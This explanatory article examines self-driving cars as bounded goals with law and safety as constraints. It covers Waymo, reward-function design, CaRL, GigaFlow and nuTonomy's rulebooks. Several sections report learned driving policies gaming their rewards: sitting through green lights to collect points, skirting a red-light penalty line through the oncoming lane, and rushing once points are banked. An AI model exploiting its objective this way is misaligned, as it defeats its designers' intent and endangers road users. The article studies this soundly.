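# Self-driving cars as a test of bounded goals: one destination, with law and safety as constraints

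## What a self-driving car is asked to do

In a driverless car, software does all the steering, braking and accelerating, with nobody behind the wheel. The passenger supplies an address. Everything else, from the route to the gap the car leaves beside a cyclist, is up to the software and the engineers who built it. Such rides are now routine in parts of the United States. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was serving 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulators' data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

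Each of those rides had a goal, which was to reach the address, and constraints on how the car could get there, such as staying within the law or avoiding collisions. Two airport rides, one imaginary and one real, show different ways that combining a goal with constraints can go wrong.

The imaginary ride comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In *Friendly AI*, an excerpt from his book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) supposes that someone asks a future self-driving car to get to the airport "as fast as possible". If the car takes this literally, the passenger arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit", and the car can fairly reply, "That's what you asked for." The institute's undated page *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* has nearly the same sentence, about "an obedient intelligent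 car".

Tegmark argues that people leave most of what they want unstated because it seems obvious to them. Taxi passengers, for example, don't tell the driver that they would rather not vomit. The story is therefore about missing constraints, but the wording of the goal matters too. A car told only to drive to the airport has met its goal once it arrives. Adding "as fast as possible" means that a quicker plan is always better, however quick the current one is, so the car will break any constraint the passenger forgot to mention if that saves a few seconds.

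On 9 December 2024, Mike Johns, a technology entrepreneur from Los Angeles, took a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, to catch a flight from Phoenix. The car began circling a car park near his pickup point. Johns counted eight laps, according to Lake's *A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*. A support agent mentioned a possible "routing issue" over the speakers and told him that she couldn't control the car but was trying to get it to pull over. Waymo put the delay at just over five minutes, according to Fox Business' *Passenger in Waymo self-driving car gets stuck circling parking lot*. The support team got the car out of its loop, the car finished the trip, and Johns caught his flight.

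Tegmark's car reaches the airport but disregards law and safety on the way. Johns's car got no closer to the airport for five minutes, though it hit nothing and hurt nobody.

### Why a trip looks like a safe goal

A trip to one address is close to an ideal example of a bounded objective, meaning a goal that a machine can fully meet with limited effort, in a limited area and time. The car meets the goal when it arrives, and arriving again earns nothing extra. Tegmark describes a contrasting case, a superintelligence whose only goal is to play Go as well as possible. More computing power could always improve its play a little, so in his example it rebuilds the solar system into a computer. A car driving to an airport has no comparable reason to keep acquiring resources.

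A driverless system is also limited to an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which it has approval to drive. These domains are growing fast. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five service areas within a week in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). People at the company made that decision, and no car extended its own territory to complete a ride.

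A single trip is a bounded goal, but a robotaxi business is less clearly bounded. When one passenger gets out, the car goes to find or wait for another, and Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger.

The cases in the following sections test whether a goal with an end point and constraints is safe when a real car pursues it on real streets. Whether such bounds would also restrain a far more capable system is a theoretical question. A limited goal removes the worry that the car will go after more than it needs. But the engineers may still have omitted a constraint that matters, ranked the constraints badly, or failed to give the car the means to tell when each one applies.

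### From an address to a steering angle

The software first uses the goal, a destination, to plan a street-by-street route like one from a phone's navigation app. The route gives little guidance for the next five seconds of driving, when nearly all the danger arises, so the rest of the software handles that part.

The car next has to perceive its surroundings. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, lidar supplies precise shapes, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. A detailed stored map is another input, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The software uses these inputs to build a list of objects and road features, then predicts what other road users will do. It also generates candidate trajectories for the car, which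 are paths with timing, usually a few seconds long. The planner is the part of the software that compares these trajectories and picks one.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one large learned model that handles most of the driving and a language-and-vision component that helps in unusual situations. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, this component can prompt the car to turn around or take another street, even if the lane is physically clear.

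Constraints enter at several stages. Some come from the map and the perceived scene, since a car cannot obey a stop sign that is in neither. Others enter during training. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for what it does. A second model, the Critic, detects bad driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. On the road, a separate validation layer, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop", checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

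Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" systems, in which a neural network takes in raw sensor data and directly outputs steering commands. In a pure end-to-end system, the constraints exist only in what the network learned in training. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. Axios points out that this argument also suits a company with a long head start, and that it does not settle the debate. Thirumalai also says that "the AI can only make sense of what it sees", which applies to either design.

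When a scene remains unclear, the car can call on remote assistance staff, who answer its questions or suggest a path. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a building site with oddly arranged cones, where the car asks which lane the cones are meant to close and an agent checks live camera feeds before answering. In harder cases, the agent can request a particular lane or propose a whole path, which the car may follow or reject. The car may also stop. Agents do not watch over each ride. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43.

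Companies differ in how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, covers the answers of seven firms. Tesla allows its remote staff to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, and all seven firms refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Several design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a safe stop, typically at the roadside, if the connection fails. All seven said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this, because federal investigators found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus after relying on an agent's wrong information. Remote advice can therefore also lead a car to violate a constraint.

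### A truck in the lane and a double line beside it

A small case shows the ways a planner could weigh its goal against the constraints. A double-parked delivery truck blocks the car's lane. The oncoming lane, across a solid double line to the left, is empty. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* uses much the same scene to show that road rules conflict in ordinary driving. Suppose the planner can wait behind the truck, cross the line for 15 metres and carry on, or squeeze through the gap between the truck and the line, with a 1-in-200 chance of hitting someone who steps out.

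One option is to make both rules hard constraints, which no plan may break. The car can't cross the line, and it can't squeeze past the truck if the planner counts that much risk as a breach, so it waits. This is fine if the truck leaves in a minute, but the wait can be longer. A San Francisco rider quoted in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Hard constraints can also leave the planner with no options in an emergency, when every available plan may break one of them. Few constraints are hard by nature. In the driving example of *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025), the top priority is the mechanical limit on the steering angle, which no software can override. Staying on the road ranks lower, as something the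 car should do but can give up if it must.

Another option is to put everything on one scale. Each violation gets a penalty weight, the number of points a plan loses for it, and the planner picks the plan with the highest total. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists what such a total may have to include: progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. To use invented figures, suppose each metre of progress adds one point, crossing the line subtracts 50 and a collision subtracts 10,000. Passing the truck gains 60 metres. Waiting scores 0, and crossing the line scores 60 − 50 = 10. The squeeze, with a 1-in-200 chance of hitting a person, scores 60 − 10,000/200 = 10, so the planner rates it the same as crossing a painted line.

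Now suppose an engineer decides that the car crosses too many lines and doubles the penalty for crossing to 100. Crossing now scores −40, waiting scores 0, and the squeeze still scores 10, so the car chooses the squeeze. The higher penalty has made the car more law-abiding but also more dangerous.

A priority order, in which a higher rule always beats a lower one, prevents that particular trade. Mathematicians call this kind of order lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters tie. *Commonsense-Grounded Path Planning from Abstract Instructions* (2026) describes one for a robot choosing a route. Each route gets a list of penalties, one for each level of importance, with distance last, and the planner compares the lists entry by entry from the top. A breach at a high level therefore outweighs any amount of distance. With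 collisions ranked above lines, the squeeze loses to both alternatives at the first entry, however much progress it would gain.

The choice between waiting and crossing the line depends on where the trip itself ranks among the rules. If progress comes last, the car waits, and is as stuck as it was under hard constraints. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, by Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, treats arrival as a requirement and looks for the plan that reaches the goal with the least violation of the safety rules. Under that approach, the car crosses the line for as few metres as it can. The robotaxi firm nuTonomy built its software on a ranking of rules. According to GlobalSpec, it put "don't cross the centerline" below the rules against hitting things and on the same level as keeping up speed.

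If strict ranking puts any reduction in collision risk ahead of all lower-priority goals, the best plan is usually to stay parked, because the risk on a public road is never exactly zero. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) addresses this with thresholds, which someone still has to choose. Once the risk under a high-priority rule is below its threshold, the planner gives no credit for lowering it further and moves on to the next rule.

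Real systems mix these methods. Waymo's training uses rewards and penalties, while its validation layer resembles hard constraints. Waymo's two posts on the design give neither weights nor a ranking, so outsiders have to infer them from how the cars behave. The rider who once waited behind the furniture now finds that Waymos drive around such obstacles.

### Wrong rules and misread scenes

There are two broad explanations for a car's bad behaviour. The first is a specification failure, in which the car follows its rules but the rules are missing, wrong or wrongly ranked. The doubled line penalty above is one example. Another is Tegmark's airport ride, where the car interprets the road correctly but has no rule about police or vomit. Knox and colleagues include missing rules among their checks for reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's behaviour. An outcome that does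 not appear in the formula does not affect the score.

In a recognition failure, the rule is right, but the car misreads the scene and so misapplies the rule or omits it. It might take the double-parked truck for one waiting at a red light and queue behind it. It might miss a worn double line and cross it without any penalty. Fixing either error requires better sensors, maps or training data, not better rules.

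A real incident can involve both a perception error and a gap in the car's rules. If a car mistakes a parked truck for a queue of traffic and waits behind it for twenty minutes, it has misread the scene, and its rules also lack a limit on how long to wait before trying something else.

Johns's ride is hard to classify because too little is known about its cause. According to *I'm getting dizzy*, Waymo told Ars Technica that a regular software update had fixed the problem, but did not answer when asked whether the update changed only the routing at that spot or something more general. Johns's spokesperson said Johns never received an explanation. If the car had the wrong location for the exit, that was a recognition failure. If nothing in its rules made an eighth lap of the same car park a reason to stop and ask for help, that was a specification failure, and both could have happened.

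## Reward functions that trade progress against crashes

The delivery-truck example used invented penalty weights, but researchers who train cars by reinforcement learning have to choose real ones. Training makes the actions that earned more points more likely. Those points are the only signal of what the engineers want, so a badly chosen weight affects how the car drives.

In 2021, Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI examined the reward functions in 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of these papers closely. Only one of the ten described its learning problem in full, so they had to request the missing details for the other nine. They also proposed eight checks for flaws in a reward function. Four cover definite faults: points for habits instead of outcomes, a bad drive that scores above a better one, too much tolerance of crashes,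 and loopholes. The other four cover warning signs: missing outcomes, outcomes that count twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete documentation.

### Points for good habits

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function clearly rewarded driving habits. One gave points for staying near the centre of the lane, another for overtaking, and a third deducted points for changing lanes. These habits are hints about how to drive well, not a passenger's reason for taking a taxi, and rewarding them is called reward shaping. Designers are tempted to use it because most of the value of a drive comes at the end. A system early in training that crashes in the first minute never reaches the end, so it learns little about which of its actions were good.

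Hints cause trouble when good driving means ignoring them. Penalizing every lane change encourages a car to stay in its lane even when a pedestrian ahead is behaving erratically. In one of the 19 papers, cars trained for a racing game did not take the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Some methods of adding hints provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but they require the designer to state the true objective separately. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight used shaping, and none of those stated the true objective separately.

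### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The most direct of the checks compares a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues could work out both scores for nine reward functions. Seven of them gave the crashed car the higher score, because the points for half a trip outweighed the penalty for the collision.

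The other two functions put the drives in the right order, but that is a low bar. It is more revealing to ask how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Suppose the car completes its trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. At the indifference point, driving and parking have the same expected score:

G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1−p)·G(crash)

G is the total score for a drive. Take a 1 km trip that earns 1,000 points per km, and let a crash cost C points. Parking scores 0, a completed trip scores 1,000, and a crash halfway scores 500 − C. This gives

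0 = 1,000p + (1−p)(500 − C)

p/(1−p) = (C − 500)/1,000

The ratio p/(1−p) is the number of completed trips per crash. Each completed trip covers 1 km and the crashed trip covers half a kilometre, so the distance per crash is

(C − 500)/1,000 + 0.5 = C/1,000 km

Even if the crash penalty C is 10,000 points and the whole trip is worth only 1,000, driving scores as well as parking for a car that crashes every 10 km. To raise this break-even distance to a million kilometres, the designer would have to set C at 1,000,000,000. The length of the trip doesn't matter, because the break-even distance depends only on the ratio of the penalty to the points per kilometre. But adding a 1,000-point bonus for reaching the destination lowers the break-even distance for the 10,000-point penalty to 5.25 km.

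By this measure, none of the nine functions demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's. Knox and colleagues estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the usual risk for the age group by 37, so the benchmark is rough. But the gap is far too large for this to matter: the strictest of the nine functions accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre. (One of the nine came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

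A crash penalty as large as a billion points can prevent a car from learning to drive. A beginner might crash once per kilometre, gaining 1,000 points and losing a billion for each kilometre it drove. It would correctly learn to stay parked, and without practice it would never become good enough for driving to score higher than parking.

Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but deny that it justifies a low penalty in the final objective. Designers can start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves. Starting with a smaller penalty is also reward shaping, but it is explicit and temporary. The penalty that keeps a learner practising changes with its driving ability, even though the harm done by a crash stays the same. In 2021 they had not tested this argument experimentally, and they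 listed a demonstration among their suggestions for future work.

### Loopholes, gaps and tuning

A loophole in a reward function lets a car collect points without doing what the designer wanted, and the standard example is driving in circles. If the function rewards distance covered, a lap of the block earns as much as driving the same distance towards the destination, and the car can repeat it forever. (Nothing suggests that this caused Johns's eight laps of the car park.) In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that researchers often still use distance or speed to measure progress, so a car can earn points while moving away from its goal. Abouelazm and his colleagues recommend measuring distance along the planned route instead.

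Knox and colleagues found no blatant loophole in the 19 papers, perhaps because the authors had already noticed any such behaviour and tuned it away, but subtler loopholes can survive. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Roach, a popular earlier system for the driving simulator CARLA. Roach's reward includes points for matching a target speed. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car earns all of these points with no risk of a collision. CARLA's lights often have long reds and short greens, and some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red. Many of them stopped doing this later in training, but the final versions still slowed down as they approached a green light.

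Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers whose reward functions ignored passenger comfort, so the car lost no points for braking or swerving violently. Many functions also give every collision the same penalty, whether the car taps a bumper or hits a pedestrian at speed. If a function deducts 1 point for each second of waiting and 100 for a collision, a car stuck behind an obstacle for more than 100 seconds would score better by driving into it.

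Designers usually find their weights by training a car, watching it drive, changing the numbers and repeating the process. All eight sets of authors who told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had worked this way. The method catches gross faults, but it also fits the weights to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training, and nobody knows how the same weights will work under other conditions. Knox and colleagues accept changing the formula when a designer watches the car and realises that it never described good driving, but they object to changing the definition of the task so that a particular algorithm does better at it.

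### CaRL pays for completing the route

Jaeger and colleagues, at the University of Tübingen, stripped the reward down. Their system, CaRL, has one source of points, which is progress along the route. At each step,

reward = (percentage of the route just completed) × (soft penalty factors) − T

The soft factors equal 1 while the car drives properly and shrink when it doesn't. The factor for speeding falls steadily to zero at 8 km/h over the limit, so a car going 4 km/h over earns half points. Driving in the oncoming lane earns nothing. If a one-second forecast shows the car hitting something, it earns half points for the next 50 seconds.

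Serious infractions end the drive, so the car can't collect any more reward. These include collisions, leaving the road, running a red light or a stop sign, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. T is an extra deduction of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and zero otherwise.

The total can never exceed 100, even if the car drives in circles indefinitely, so the objective is strictly bounded. The car earns no points for waiting at a green light.

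The simple reward was harder to learn from at first. Jaeger and colleagues compared it with Roach's using CARLA's driving score, which starts from the percentage of the route completed and falls with each infraction. They also varied the mini-batch size, the number of simulated moments the algorithm averages over for each update. With mini-batches of 256, the car trained on Roach's reward scored 34 and the one trained on the simple reward scored 21. With mini-batches of 1,024, the scores were 2 for Roach's reward and 38 for the simple one.

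On many routes, the Roach-trained car had learned not to drive. By standing still, it scored well on position and direction and lost points only on speed. The worry about cars that never move is therefore justified, but here the cause was the scoring for position and direction, not a huge penalty for crashing.

Large mini-batches also made it practical to train on much more data. CaRL trained on 300 million steps, about 11 months of driving, in a week on one machine with eight graphics processors. On 36 routes with staged hazards, it scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach, and hit other vehicles about 85% less often than Roach did. A hand-written planner scored 73, but it had advance information about the type of each hazard. CaRL completed 82% of its routes on average. Its most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit, often from behind, by cars that ran red lights.

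Rewarding a car for the percentage of its route it completes leaves a problem that Knox and colleagues described in 2021. A taxi that always drops its passengers off halfway earns the same progress points as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would much rather use the taxi that cancels.

Another problem appeared when Jaeger and colleagues moved CaRL to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Each nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that finished early had already collected all its points and could no longer lose any by crashing, so training produced aggressive drivers that rushed for early progress. Reaching the goal removed the incentive to respect the constraints, a specification failure specific to goals that a car can finish. To fix this, the researchers added a survival bonus, so that 60 of the 100 points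 now come from lasting the full 15 seconds without a serious infraction.

### GigaFlow and traffic made of copies

Apple's GigaFlow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), relies on large-scale self-play, the method by which programs mastered Go. One neural network controls all the road users, up to 150 in each simulated world, so the traffic improves as the network does. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors, and used no recordings of human drivers.

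The authors call the reward minimalistic, but it has nine terms:

R = goal + collision + off-road + comfort + lane + velocity + reverse + stop line + time step

A car earns 1 point for each waypoint or destination it reaches. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line on red. It also gets small rewards for moving and staying in its lane, and a tiny penalty at each time step to discourage delay.

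At the start of each episode, every simulated driver draws most of its reward weights at random, so the traffic includes cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who go against the flow. The basic collision penalty ranges from 0 to 3 points, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The network receives its reward weights as an input, so engineers can make it drive cautiously after training by entering cautious values.

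With such values, the cars drove an average of 3 million km before one crashed or left the road. Every other driver in that test was an equally cautious copy, so the figure can't be compared with real crash rates. The tests against other kinds of traffic are more informative. GigaFlow scored 93.8 on nuPlan, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier system. In 44,097 short scenes from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions, and its developers judged that five of them were both avoidable and GigaFlow's fault.

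Reinforcement learning usually discounts future points, so waiting at a red light lowers the value of the points a car can earn beyond it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to ten seconds at most during training, so that no driver with a substantial red-light penalty would gain by running one to reach the goal sooner. They report that the trained cars also waited at the much longer lights in some benchmarks. CaRL discounts far more steeply than GigaFlow, with points ten seconds away counting for about 37% of their full value, compared with about 97% in GigaFlow. The discount is not part of the reward formula, but it affects how much a car loses by waiting, which is one reason Knox and colleagues want papers to publish the two together.

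Later work casts some doubt on how much self-play contributes. Jaeger and colleagues trained a version of CaRL without self-play, using a thousandth of GigaFlow's data, and it scored 93.1 on nuPlan, close to GigaFlow's result. Its reward was tuned to nuPlan's scoring. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

### Running the checks on the newer rewards

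Neither paper reports how crashing compares with parking, but the published formulas are enough to work it out. The figures here leave out small terms such as lane-keeping. The GigaFlow figures are for the cautious settings, a single destination and a crash at 36 km/h. The nuPlan figures are for a crash halfway through the 15 seconds.

| Reward function | Completed drive | Crash halfway | Parked | Share of drives that can crash before parking scores better |
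|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, C = 10,000 | 1,000 | −9,500 | 0 | about 10% |
| CaRL in CARLA | 100 | 49 | 0 | no limit |
| CaRL in nuPlan | 100 | about 50 | 60 | about 80% |
| GigaFlow | 1 | −4 | 0 | 20% |

CaRL's original reward fails the simplest check because crashing halfway scores 49 and staying parked scores 0. On one of its 1 km training routes, a car that drives more than 10 metres before crashing scores higher than one that stays parked. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the crash deduction small so that an untrained policy would not lose points by setting off. Parking does score higher than crashing halfway with the survival bonus in nuPlan and with GigaFlow's cautious settings. But all of these functions fail the stricter check on risk. With GigaFlow's reward, for example, driving a 1 km trip scores higher than parking as long as the car averages more than 4.5 km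 between crashes.

GigaFlow's cars nevertheless went 3 million km between incidents. The indifference point is the crash rate a reward function would allow, and a trained car can do far better if it loses little reward by driving safely. In a simulator, a skilled driver can usually collect all its points without hitting anything, so even a small crash penalty makes the crash-free drive score highest. The size of the penalty matters when the car has to give up progress to be safe, such as when deciding whether to pull out with its view blocked or whether to set off in fog. Failing this check therefore doesn't reliably predict crashes in simulation, but it is a good reason not to use the reward function to decide whether a real car should be on the road.

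The newer rewards do better on the other checks, with exceptions. CaRL and GigaFlow both document their rewards far more fully than most of the 19 did. But CaRL reduces a car's points as it strays from the centre of its lane, which Knox and colleagues give as an example of shaping. Jaeger and colleagues kept this factor because cars trained without it ignored lanes and drove in a way that looked unnatural. GigaFlow's reward also has several shaping terms. CaRL gives the same penalty for hitting a person as for hitting a bollard, and GigaFlow's penalty depends on speed but not on who or what the car hits.

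Neither system has driven a real car. Both get the positions of other road users from the simulator, so their results provide no evidence about recognition failures. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that GigaFlow trained entirely on synthetic maps, and *SPACeR* (2025) warns that self-play can produce cars that behave unpredictably around people, because they have only learned to drive among copies of themselves.

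### What happened with a map of Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed GigaFlow's method. The researchers, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained their networks on a detailed map of the city's streets and hope to run the result on a car there. The networks were about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's and were trained on far less driving.

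In this simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and a car loses points if it crosses the line. Some cars learned to drive around the line through the oncoming lane and cross the junction on red without a penalty. The cars had perfect information about the light, so this was a specification failure. The designers meant to forbid entering the junction on red, but the penalty applied only to crossing the line.

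Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations by their better model in CARLA and attributed 16% to this trick. Most of the others came from a mismatch in definitions, because CARLA counts a violation if the light changes before the car is fully inside the junction. GigaFlow's cars ran very few red lights under a penalty that seems very similar, and Sisask and colleagues cannot explain why.

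They had deliberately set no penalty for passing a stop sign. Their map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are much more common in Tartu, and they did not want the car to stop at an empty junction. The cars drove past stop signs when nobody was coming, but in 14% of the 117 violations the team reviewed, the car failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The team then staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the cars had learned to avoid each other but not who has priority.

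The car treated pedestrians similarly. When someone was waiting at a crossing, it stopped in 39% of cases. When someone was already walking across, it let them go first in 85% of cases, usually by passing behind them without stopping. The reward had no term for how the car treated pedestrians, so it did not encourage the car to stop for them instead of passing behind.

Some of these repairs are easy to write down. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding penalties for driving through a junction on a red light, whichever lane the car uses, and for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross. Giving way is harder, because they have not found a general method for computing whether a car yielded at a stop line. They suggest learning such behaviour from people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* by adding a little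 human driving to self-play. If designers ranked the rules instead of weighting them, they would not have to choose the size of the penalty for each violation, but the software would still need a way to detect violations.

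## Rules ranked by priority in nuTonomy's rulebooks

nuTonomy's engineers ranked the rules for their cars instead of adding up penalties. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority ranking, which may be incomplete. The firm's production software had about 15 rules for a limited operating domain. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200. Their published examples are simplified and differ from the firm's actual specification.

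A rulebook ranks outcomes, which include the movements of everyone in the scene as well as the car's path. No outcome counts as infeasible, so in an emergency the planner can still look for the least bad one, even if every outcome involves a crash.

### Measuring a violation

A rule is a function r that gives each outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome complies with the rule and rises as the violation gets worse. The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. Censi and colleagues start with a yes/no version of a 45 km/h speed limit:

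r(x) = 0 if the car always stays below 45 km/h, and 1 otherwise

Under this rule, one second at 46 km/h scores the same as ten minutes at 80, so a car that has to exceed the limit for a more important reason gains nothing by exceeding it only slightly. The second version of the rule counts the time spent above the limit, so the car slows down again as soon as it can.

The second version also has a flaw, because it counts only the time spent over the limit. Suppose the limit is 45 km/h and a car can get clear of a hazard by driving at 50 km/h for 12 seconds or at 90 km/h for 5 seconds. The second version favours 90 km/h. A third version in the paper multiplies the time by the largest excess over the limit. It favours the slower option, whose score of 12 × 5 = 60 is lower than the faster option's 5 × 45 = 225.

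For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. The car then avoids hitting anyone if it can, and otherwise brakes to make the impact as slow as possible.

### Comparing two outcomes

Designers can rank one rule above another, give the two equal rank or leave their order open. If r′ > r means that r′ has the higher priority, the definition of "x is at least as good as y" is:

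x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

Outcome x is at least as good as y, written x ≲ y, if x does worse than y on a rule only when it does better on some higher-priority rule. Outcome x is strictly better if x ≲ y holds and y ≲ x does not. If the rules are completely ranked, this is the same lexicographic order as in the delivery-truck example.

Suppose a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. It can stay in its lane and crash, or swerve across a double solid line and hit nothing. Swerving does worse on the line rule but better on the collision rule, which ranks higher. Staying in the lane does no better on any rule ranked above the collision rule, so swerving is strictly better.

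Now suppose the swerve would end in a crash with an oncoming car. Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding crashes that are the car's own fault above avoiding crashes that others cause. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because it would be to blame for a crash in the oncoming lane. They say this ranking captures the idea behind Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's formal model of blame for crashes.

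They tried both versions on the planner of nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. With a single collision rule based on impact speed, it planned to swerve into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. With the rule split by fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which meant a faster impact but spared the other driver, who had done nothing wrong.

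### Four ways round an obstacle

Another example has an obstacle in the lane and four possible trajectories, which get longer from a to d. Three rules forbid getting blocked, crossing the lane boundary and passing too close to the obstacle. A fourth, lowest-priority rule favours shorter paths.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
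| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the designers rank the blockage rule highest and don't rank lane-keeping and clearance against each other. Trajectory a is then worse than all the others, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c are not comparable, and the planner can choose either, because each breaks a rule that the other obeys and neither rule outranks the other.

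If the designers rank lane-keeping above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If they rank clearance above lane-keeping, it is c, d, b, a. When the research car had to pass a stationary vehicle, its planner kept it within its lane, close to the vehicle, under the first ranking and took it across the lane boundary under the second.

Censi and colleagues prove that designers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any strict preference. They can rank two rules whose order was left open, add a new rule below all the others, or merge rules of equal rank into one. A new rule at the bottom can only break ties, because any difference on an older rule outranks it, whereas a new rule at the top could override all the others.

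Merging two rules can reintroduce penalty weights, because one permitted way to merge them is to take a weighted sum. In a third experiment, the researchers merged a rule against changing lanes near a junction with a rule against turning sharply, and the planned path depended on the weight they chose. Ranking still limits the weights to rules of similar importance, where a poorly chosen weight does less damage.

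### Why strict priority parks the car

Under this definition, a car stays parked if its top rule is to minimise collision risk and "arrive" ranks lower. Suppose a parked car has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision and a trip to the airport has a one-in-a-million chance. Parking does worse on the arrival rule, but its lower collision risk outweighs that because the collision rule ranks higher. Nothing can outweigh the trip's higher collision risk, because no rule ranks above that one. Parking is therefore strictly better, and would be even if the trip's risk were only two in a billion. It is also better than rolling forward one metre, if that adds any risk at all.

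This problem does not arise when the rulebook is used to score a completed drive. A trip without a crash scores zero on the collision rule, just as parking does, so the arrival rule ranks the trip higher. But a planner has to choose before other people act, so it has to compare risks.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, does this with the kind of threshold mentioned earlier. Wongpiromsarn, a co-author of the 2019 paper, gives each rule a risk measure ρ and a threshold γ, and counts only the excess:

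violation = max(ρ − γ, 0)

Plans below the threshold therefore tie on that rule. If no plan gets below it, the planner picks those that exceed it least. The risk measure can be an average, the worst case, or the average over only the worst outcomes. The last of these, used in the motorway-merging test of *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, gives a rare but terrible crash more weight than an overall average would.

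In Wongpiromsarn's worked example, a car is driving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a group of people on the pavement 25 metres ahead. One of them might step into the road, and some are more likely to if the car slows down, because they think it is giving way. The probabilities used for this are illustrative. The collision rule ranks first and measures a violation by the square of the impact speed. Lane-keeping ranks second, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, whose relative order is not specified.

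| Plan | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed squared | Average violation of the collision rule | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep going, but move over 1 metre | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | Lane-keeping |
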